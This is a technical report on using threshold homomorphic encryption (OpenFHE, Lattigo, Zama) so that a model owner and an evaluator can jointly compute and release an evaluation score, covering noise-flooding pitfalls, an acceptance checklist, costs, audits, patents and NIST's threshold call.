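The estimation run cannot use the real data, because neither side has all of it. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024) showed on OpenFHE that an estimate based on typical data can be too low, so the run should use the largest values the program allows.

The execution mode is easy to leave on the wrong setting. In estimation mode, the single-key code in OpenFHE's *Program Listing for File ckksrns-pke.cpp* adds no flooding noise, and the threshold code falls back to a noise level of 2²⁰. Both still return a result that looks right. The library's parameter guide names `SetPREMode` as the call that selects the decryption noise mode, but working code uses `SetDecryptionNoiseMode`.

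The message and flooding noise together often need a scaling factor of more than 60 bits, which doesn't fit into ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. This can be solved by rebuilding the C++ library with `NATIVE_SIZE=128` or by using the scaling technique `COMPOSITESCALINGAUTO`, which spreads the scaling factor over several machine words. The developers recommend the second option because it is faster, and it works with multiparty CKKS from version 1.5.0, according to *V1.5.0 (development) is released*. The release notes misspell the name as COMPOSINGSCALING, which causes an error in Python.

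### A wrong sum with 31 bits of precision

The thread *Using NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT for CKKS in a multiparty setting* documents, with the full code, several problems a user had with this procedure in 2026. The program encrypts 16,667.23, −12,123.213 and 1,223.9991, adds them and decrypts the sum jointly. The correct answer, 5,768.0161, should appear in each of the first three slots.

The first version returned −536.84, 54.51 and −111.15 with three key holders. With seven, it stopped with an error message about the noise. A developer pointed out that 64-bit arithmetic could not hold both the message and the noise. After the user switched to `COMPOSITESCALINGAUTO`, the error disappeared, but the result was 202.37, −8.62 and −99.10, with an estimated precision of 31 bits.

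The user then tried 128-bit arithmetic and got the same three numbers, to the last printed digit. This strongly suggested that noise was not the cause, because random noise would have changed the digits from run to run.

The cause was overflow. The user had set the multiplicative depth to 0 because the program only adds. At that depth, the only room for large values is the difference in size between the first modulus and the scaling factor, which the developer suspected was too small. With a depth of 1, the ciphertext has a further modulus, and the sum was correct.

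For example, the toy modulus of 1024 with a scaling factor of 64 has room for numbers between −8 and 8. Adding 5 and 7 gives 12·64 = 768, which is the same as −256 modulo 1024, so without noise, decryption returns −4 instead of 12. If the noise is 3, it returns about −3.95.

The reported precision doesn't reveal such an error. *Noise Estimation in OpenFHE* explains that the library sets the imaginary part of every slot to zero and measures how far it is from zero after decryption. For real messages, the coefficients of the polynomial come in pairs with opposite signs. Wrapping round shifts the two by equal and opposite amounts, so the imaginary part stays close to zero. This is an inference, but it explains how a useless result could have 31 bits of "precision". Because the figure measures only noise, the sides also have to test the program on inputs with known answers as large as any it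 may produce.

### A logarithm multiplied by seven

The earlier error message, from the run with seven key holders, deserves a second look:

- It gives the noise estimate as 60.571271.
- It gives a second figure, 16.792481, for the extra width of the flooding noise.
- It requires the two to add up to no more than 56.

The user's program had measured the noise with a single key and multiplied the estimate by seven, following the developers' advice to multiply it by the number of parties. The result, 60.571271, implies a single-key estimate of 8.653. But `GetLogError` returns a logarithm, and the error message gives the value in bits. Multiplying the noise itself by 7 adds only log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, so the correct estimate would have been 11.46 bits.

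| Key holders | Estimate as the program calculated it | Correct estimate | Sum with 16.79, as calculated | Sum with 16.79, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.31 | 9.65 | 34.10 | 26.45 |
| 3 | 25.96 | 10.24 | 42.75 | 27.03 |
| 7 | 60.57 | 11.46 | 77.36 | 28.25 |

Nobody in the thread mentions this mistake, so the diagnosis is an inference from the code and the numbers. If the diagnosis is right, the run with seven holders would have passed the check even in 64-bit arithmetic, although the overflow could still have spoiled the result. With three holders, the flooding noise was more than 50,000 times as wide as necessary. For two parties, the correct adjustment is to add 1 to the estimate.

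The developers also suggest running the estimation with all parties, which makes the adjustment unnecessary. But in estimation mode the threshold code adds noise of 2²⁰ for each holder, which would raise an estimate of about 9 bits to 20 or more. The release run would then add far more noise than it needs. This is safe but wastes about 11 bits of precision, so the single-key estimate plus 1 seems better.

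The figure of 16.792481 equals 30/2 + log₂ √12 to six decimal places. This matches a standard deviation of √(12·α)·2^(s/2) times the estimated noise, with a statistical security s of 30 bits and a single release (α = 1). The user's program sets neither value, so these are evidently the defaults.

The formula of Li and colleagues has 24·n where this one has 12. For the 8,192 coefficients in the user's program, it gives 23.79 bits, exactly 7 more. `GetLogError` may already account for the number of coefficients. If it doesn't, the flooding noise is 7 bits too small, which lowers s from 30 to 16. Until the two parties have checked this in the source code of their version, they can add 7 bits to the noise estimate.

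Two rivals who use a key 16 times should replace the defaults by calling `SetNumAdversarialQueries` with 16 and `SetStatisticalSecurity` with 64. This raises the default figure of 16.79 bits to 35.79. Adding the two-party estimate of 9.65 gives 45.4 bits, or 52.4 with the extra 7 bits. Both totals are within the limit of 56 for this simple addition, but the higher one leaves only about 6 or 7 bits of precision, too few for a score out of 1,000. In that case, the release would need `COMPOSITESCALINGAUTO`.

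### When a key holder drops out

Since version 1.1, OpenFHE has supported decryption when some key holders are missing. After key generation, the parties run an extra round in which each splits its key share among the others, either additively or by Shamir's method, as a developer describes in *I would like to ask if there are any differences*. If a party drops out, the remaining ones use these pieces to recover its part of the decryption. This works only if a minority of the parties is missing. The library's test uses three parties, any two of whom can decrypt.

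An owner and an evaluator cannot use this between themselves, because one party out of two is not a minority. They have to rely on backups or custodians within each side.

The feature may also be missing from Python. Svetlana asked in *A subset of the keys to perform computation and decryption* whether a subset of five parties could decrypt. A developer replied that the C++ version was experimental and the Python wrapper did not include it. That reply may be out of date, because OpenFHE's *Releases* describes wrapper version 1.5.0.0, from February 2026, as adding everything except one kind of CKKS bootstrapping. Anyone who depends on the feature should check that the installed version has the calls.

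### Acceptance checklist

Both sides should go through this list with made-up data before anyone encrypts a real answer:

- **Separate shares.** Neither side's program ever loads the other's secret key, and nobody calls the form of `MultipartyKeyGen` that takes a list of secret keys.
- **Moduli.** Both sides print the moduli and compare them. With the `HYBRID` key-switching technique, security depends on the ciphertext modulus times an auxiliary modulus. Since version 1.5.0, the public key no longer lists the auxiliary one, so they have to read it from the crypto parameters.
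- **Noise mode.** For BFV, the log shows `NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY`. For CKKS, it shows `NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT` together with `EXEC_EVALUATION`.
- **Known answers.** Dummy tests with 0, 731 and 1,000 correct answers decrypt to exactly these totals, after rounding in CKKS. The sides ignore the reported precision until they do.
- **Evaluation keys.** The dummy tests put correct answers in the first, last and middle slots, so that a faulty summation key changes the total.
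- **Other slots.** The sides inspect the fused result before calling `SetLength`. Every slot but the first is zero, or pure noise in CKKS.
- **Missing and doubled parts.** Fusion with only one partial decryption, or with two lead calls, gives a number that the program rejects as out of range.
- **CKKS estimate.** It comes from the largest allowed values. For two holders, the sides have added 1 to it, not doubled it, and they have set the statistical security and the number of releases themselves.
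- **Count.** The sides run most of these tests under a temporary joint key, repeat only a few with the real one and enter those in the release ledger.

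## Cost and maturity of the available libraries

A joint release takes computing time and network traffic to generate the keys, send them and the encrypted inputs, run the model, score its answers and decrypt the result. Each step's share of the total depends mostly on whether the model runs on encrypted data.

Most systems with published timings encrypt only the model's input, because they serve a customer who queries a provider's model, and the provider can already read its own weights. Encrypting the weights too is slower, so these timings apply to an evaluation only if the model's owner keeps the weights in plaintext.

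### A budget for 1,000 questions

In a 2019 experiment, Chen and colleagues encrypted both an image of a digit and the network's weights. One image took about 1.8 seconds under two separate keys, so 1,000 images would take about 30 minutes. A joint key would be faster. In their benchmarks, a CKKS multiplication took 2.8 times as long with two keys as with one, and a rotation took twice as long. If a joint key speeds up the whole program by a factor between these two, 1,000 images would take 11 to 15 minutes.

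The network produces ten encrypted numbers per image, one for each digit, and the program has to test whether the correct digit has the largest. With 16 slots per image, two ciphertexts of 8,192 slots hold the results for all 1,000:

1. The program packs the results into the two ciphertexts, with one rotation per image. At 24 milliseconds each, this takes about 24 seconds.
2. It multiplies them by the encrypted answer key to pick out the correct digit's number, copies that number into all of the image's slots and subtracts the ten original numbers. This uses two levels.
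3. It applies the sign polynomial f 14 times, which is enough for differences of 0.01 and uses 28 levels.
4. It sets the correct digit's own slot to 1, converts the other signs to 0 or 1 and multiplies them all together. The product is 1 only if the correct digit beat every other one. This uses four levels.
5. It masks the remaining slots, which uses one level, and adds up the marks.

Steps 2 to 4 take about 33 multiplications per ciphertext, or 4 seconds for both ciphertexts. They need far more levels than a 438-bit modulus provides, so the key holders must jointly refresh the ciphertexts. With 60 bits per level and 240 bits reserved for the masks, each refresh provides three levels. Two ciphertexts that each need 35 levels therefore require about 24 refreshes in total.

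| Stage | Computation | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Joint encryption and relinearization keys | 0.18 s | 25 MB per party |
| Encrypted images and weights | Not timed | 1.77 GB |
| Running the network | 11 to 15 min | None |
| Scoring | About 30 s | None |
| 24 refreshes, if each costs as much as a key switch | 0.6 s | 76 MB per party |
| Switching the score to a recipient's key | 0.025 s | 3 MB per party |

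The timings come from different machines and the figure for refreshes is an estimate, so only the proportions mean much. The neural network accounts for about 95% of the computation. Splitting the key adds less than a second, excluding communication delays and the rotation keys. Each rotation key requires about 7 megabytes of traffic.

Most of the overhead from splitting the key is indirect. If the parties need 32,768 coefficients to accommodate flooding noise, ciphertexts more than double in size. If every operation slows down in proportion, the network takes 25 to 33 minutes instead of 11 to 15. Checking key generation with a hundred cut-and-choose runs takes only 18 seconds of computation but adds 2.5 gigabytes of traffic per party, more than all the encrypted images.

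If an enclave runs the model and the parties encrypt only the grading, the encrypted computation is one BFV multiplication and 12 rotations, which take less than a second. Transferring the keys takes longer. The 12 rotation keys and the relinearization key come to about 111 megabytes per party, which takes 9 seconds to send on a 100-megabit line.

These figures can't simply be scaled up to a language model, which processes many tokens per question and is deep enough to need bootstrapping, while newer hardware and better packing would shorten each operation. Rajore and colleagues' measurements of Llama2-7B give some idea of how the alternatives perform. At the speeds they measured, 1,000 samples would take 54 seconds on an H100 in confidential mode. Secure multi-party computation would take about 3 hours and 25 minutes and generate nearly 39 terabytes of traffic.

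Graphics cards can already run parts of the threshold layer, such as the joint generation of a sparse key, which took Min and colleagues 2 seconds. According to the abstract of a talk at a NIST workshop (2026), threshold CKKS in CryptoLab's HEaaN library takes less than 0.1 seconds for one AES-128 encryption and less than a second for a Dilithium signature, both computed under a split key. These are the speakers' own figures, and both tasks are small, fixed programs compared with a neural network.

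### OpenFHE, Lattigo and Zama's software

Three code bases are realistic candidates for a joint release:

| | OpenFHE | Lattigo | Zama's threshold software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | C++, with a Python wrapper | Go | Rust |
| Schemes with a split key | BFV, BGV, CKKS | BFV, BGV, CKKS | TFHE, with BFV and BGV in the version for NIST |
| Who can decrypt | All holders, or t of n | All holders, or t of n | The honest holders, even if others refuse |
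| Security | Passive | Passive | Active, if fewer than a third of the holders are malicious |
| Licence | BSD 2-Clause | Apache 2.0 | BSD 3-Clause Clear |
| Two holders who distrust each other | Yes, with added checks | Yes, with added checks | No |

The open-source threshold FHE implementations in OpenFHE and Lattigo are passively secure. In January 2026, Alexandru and colleagues, whose team maintains both libraries, described all current open-source implementations this way. That is too broad, because Zama's code is also public, and *TFHE, ZHEnith and Nexus* (Ballandras, Bootland and colleagues, 2026) describes its protocols as robust, meaning that they still deliver the correct output when some holders send false messages.

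Robustness does not help when the only holders are an owner and an evaluator, because a group needs at least four members to tolerate one cheat. The minimum is five for some of Zama's protocols for large groups, because their preparatory phase requires that fewer than a quarter of the holders be malicious.

Accounts of OpenFHE's t-of-n support also differ. Alexandru and colleagues list it as supported for BFV, BGV and CKKS, while the developer who answered Svetlana on the forum called it experimental. Both can be right, since a library can include code that isn't ready for production. The developers say it tolerates only one missing holder with additive sharing, or just under half of them with Shamir sharing, so a side that wants any two of its five custodians to be enough would have to divide its share itself.

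It is unclear whether Zama's software supports threshold BFV and BGV. Bootland and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their specification described threshold protocols for both schemes that Zama's software did not include, but the description of Zama's threshold repository lists both alongside TFHE. According to the same description, the repository is a snapshot for the NIST submission and is not actively maintained, and users are referred to the company's key management code. Anyone who downloads the code linked in the NIST documents would therefore miss later fixes.

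OpenFHE is the better starting point for grading in BFV because its BFV flooding mode has a wide margin. Lattigo suits a release that re-encrypts the score for a named recipient, since Mouchet and colleagues built and timed that protocol with it, but users have to set the flooding noise themselves. IBM's HElayers toolkit may save some work in running a neural network under a joint key. HElayers added multiparty encryption through OpenFHE in July 2024, according to IBM's *Changelog* (2024).

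### Bugs and audits

In June 2026, the latest release on OpenFHE's announcements page was version 1.5.1, from 10 April. *V1.5.1 (stable) is released* describes two fixes that matter for jointly releasing results. Earlier versions could choose too few coefficients for the modulus in some multiparty BFV and BGV programs, making the encryption weaker than the chosen security level. Multiparty BFV could also decrypt incorrectly with one family of multiplication methods, and several key-recovery attacks exploit wrong results.

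OpenFHE 1.2.0, released in June 2024, fixed an earlier case of the first problem, in which errors in parameter estimates had allowed insecure settings with hybrid key switching. It also added a validator for application specifications, which helps users describe what their program will compute. Two rivals should still look up the permitted modulus themselves and count the auxiliary modulus towards it.

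C4DT's *Lattigo*, a page by the Center for Digital Trust at the Swiss university EPFL, reports that the company ELCA reviewed version 2.0.0 of Lattigo in November 2020 and found no critical or high-risk issues in the time it had. The review gives little assurance about the library today. An auditor can find the code correct even if the protocol it implements leaks the key, and the review predates Li and Micciancio's attack on CKKS, the t-of-n scheme, and the library's transfer to the company Tune Insight with version 3.0.0. Version 2.0.0 also belongs to the generation for which Checri and colleagues reported that users could not add flooding noise at all.

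According to Ballandras and colleagues, external companies have rigorously audited Zama's Rust code, and Zama has tested it in production. That is the strongest claim for any of the three, but it comes from Zama and concerns protocols that two rivals could not use. Before relying on any audit, the sides should ask which version and functions it covered, and whether the auditors examined the flooding noise.

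Zama's engineers also found a practical obstacle to checking a score by recomputing it. TFHE uses floating-point arithmetic, which different processors round differently. The same homomorphic program produced identical ciphertexts on the x86 processors they tried but different ones on ARM processors, although all of them decrypted correctly. Two sides that compare hashes of TFHE ciphertexts should therefore agree on the type of processor beforehand.

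### Licences and patents

All three licences allow commercial use of the code under copyright law. They differ on patents, which can restrict a method no matter who wrote the program. Lattigo's Apache 2.0 licence includes a patent licence from everyone who contributed code. OpenFHE's BSD 2-Clause licence does not mention patents. Zama's BSD 3-Clause Clear licence expressly grants no patent rights, so a company that uses the code commercially may need a separate agreement with Zama. Ballandras and colleagues promise to list Zama's published patent claims in their final submission to NIST.

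Alexandru and colleagues disclose that Duality Technologies, which employs several OpenFHE developers, holds US patent 11,962,679 on threshold FHE key generation. Switching from OpenFHE to Lattigo would not necessarily avoid the patent, because Lattigo's licence covers only the patents of its own contributors. But a patent can only cover what was new when its owner applied for it, and Asharov and colleagues published the method of adding key shares in 2012. The patent's claims determine whether it covers the simple two-party procedure, and a patent lawyer should read them before a commercial release.

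### Where organisations use split keys

One of the best-known applications is in cancer research. OpenFHE's developers published their multiparty CKKS algorithms in *Collaborative Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Oncological Data using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, a study of how institutions can analyse patients' data together while keeping it encrypted. OpenFHE 1.3.0, released in May 2025, added two-party interactive bootstrapping from the same study.

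If every institution holds an additive share, each can block decryption, just as a model owner and an evaluator can. Medical partners all want a correct statistic, and none of them gains if a survival rate comes out too high, so passive security is a reasonable assumption for them, though a curious partner could still exploit weak flooding noise. A model owner, however, gains directly from one more correct answer, so it has a reason to alter its partial decryption.

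Zama's key management system protects encrypted data on blockchains. In *Introducing Zama's Threshold Key Management System (TKMS)*, Cong, Dahl and colleagues explain that several parties generate the key shares in a ceremony and never recombine them. Ballandras and colleagues give two reasons for choosing TFHE. Encrypted account balances have to be exact, and bootstrapping has to be fast because nobody knows in advance how many programs will process a balance.

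Thirteen organisations took part in the key ceremony of November 2025, and the protocol tolerates up to four that are offline or malicious. A blockchain needs this tolerance because users would lose access to their money if a single operator stopped decryption. It is a defect for a jointly controlled score, because an owner with one of the 13 shares could not veto decryption. If the owner and the evaluator divided the shares between them, one would control at least seven, more than the four that the protocol can withstand.

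### The NIST call for threshold schemes

The US standards agency NIST is collecting threshold schemes for many purposes, including signatures and homomorphic encryption. NIST (2026) set out the rules in January in its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*. Each team first previews its plans in writing and in a talk, then submits a package with a specification, an open-source implementation, measurements and notes on patents. After a period of public analysis, NIST will write a report that may recommend further steps. Ballandras and colleagues point out that the process does not lead to a standard, although they expect the public documentation to give users more confidence. Ordinary TFHE is going through a separate standardization process at ISO.

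By October 2026, NIST had listed 60 previews, five of them in the category for fully homomorphic encryption: PANTHERIA, Zama, Kryptallage, MOZI and Tulva. PANTHERIA's 26 members include developers of OpenFHE and Lattigo as well as Zyskind and Peikert, two of the authors of the joint rounding protocol. The team also maintains Poulpy, a Rust library for a relative of TFHE, which so far works only with a single key. Its proposal and Zama's suit different users:

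| | PANTHERIA | Zama's Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes | BFV, BGV and a variant of FHEW | TFHE, BFV and BGV |
| Malicious holders during decryption | All but one, in some versions | Fewer than a third |
| If a holder refuses | Decryption stops when all must take part | Decryption continues |
| Two rival holders | Planned | Unsuitable |
| Status | Implementation in preparation | Deployed on blockchains, according to Zama |

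PANTHERIA is the more relevant of the two for an owner and an evaluator, because Alexandru and colleagues explicitly plan for two parties and for a dishonest majority. They intend to decrypt with joint rounding, which removes the ciphertext noise before anyone sees it. They claim up to 20,000 times the throughput and 37 times the speed per decryption of earlier work. The factor of 37 matches the ratio between the 316 milliseconds that Zyskind and colleagues gave for Noah's Ark and the 8.5 milliseconds they gave for their own method.

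The plans contain no actively secure version of CKKS. Joint rounding needs a gap between neighbouring messages, which CKKS lacks. Parties that want protection against cheating during decryption should therefore compute the scores in BFV or BGV, even if the model runs in CKKS.

PANTHERIA's planned features also include decomposed BFV, a new variant that splits large messages into digits so that the noise grows more slowly. A prototype multiplies 64-bit numbers in about 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with several seconds in TFHE. The variant is hardly necessary for counting up to 1,000 correct answers, but it might be for computing a weighted score with many digits. The company Fhenix has filed provisional patent applications for it.

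### Active security for the other stages

Actively secure decryption stops an owner from adding 64 to its last message, but not from publishing a rogue key part or submitting a test question instead of the score. Alexandru and colleagues will decide later whether to include the zero-knowledge proofs of Hwang and colleagues for key generation and the Laminate method for the computation. Until then, two rivals would need commitments, tests and an approval procedure alongside the new decryption protocol.

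No homomorphic encryption scheme can meet IND-CCA2, the strongest commonly used security definition and the one NIST's encryption standards aim for. Under that definition, an attacker may request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it wants to break. The attacker can add an encryption of zero to the forbidden ciphertext and submit the sum, which decrypts to the same message, as the owner did with the evaluator's disguised answer. PANTHERIA therefore aims for active security in the individual stages, and the parties have to restrict which ciphertexts reach decryption.

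Zama's ZHEnith covers part of the input stage by letting a party prove that it encrypted a TFHE ciphertext correctly. Such a proof would stop a party from submitting an input with excessive noise, but it would not show that the answer key is right. A quantum computer could forge these proofs, but it could not use old ones to read the inputs. According to Ballandras and colleagues, a recipient can avoid the forgery problem for now by checking each proof on arrival and then discarding it. The proofs depend on a common reference string, a set of public values used to make and check them. The parties have to generate it together in a separate ceremony so that nobody has a hidden way to forge proofs.

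Laminate produces its proof by further homomorphic computation. The computing party keeps the intermediate results of its program and computes an encrypted proof from them, which uses just one extra multiplicative level. Alexandru and colleagues report three figures:

- The extra level makes the original computation at most about twice as expensive.
- Generating the proof adds an overhead of roughly 10 to 100 times.
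- The proof takes up only 0.27 megabytes.

With an overhead of this size, a BFV program that runs for 15 minutes would take between 2.5 and 25 hours. The proof is worth that time only when the weights are in plaintext, and it would then also have to hide them. If the weights were encrypted, the evaluator could simply repeat the program in 15 minutes.

A split key creates another difficulty, which the PANTHERIA slides do not discuss. The verifier has to decrypt a Laminate proof before checking it, so with a joint key, both sides would have to apply their shares to a ciphertext that only the computing party vouches for. A dishonest owner could submit an encrypted test question and call it a proof. Checking the proof inside the joint decryption, along the lines Viand and colleagues suggest, would avoid this, but somebody would have to build and time such a protocol.

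Nobody will be able to compare finished systems for a while. In January 2026, Alexandru and colleagues considered it too early to report comprehensive measurements. They plan to publish how much slower and larger each actively secure component is than its conventional counterpart, which would let two rivals measure the overhead of protection against cheating. The original schedule in NIST's *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026) had previews in January, April and June and complete packages in October. The third round of talks instead ran from 30 September to 13 October, and NIST left the package deadlines to be confirmed afterwards.
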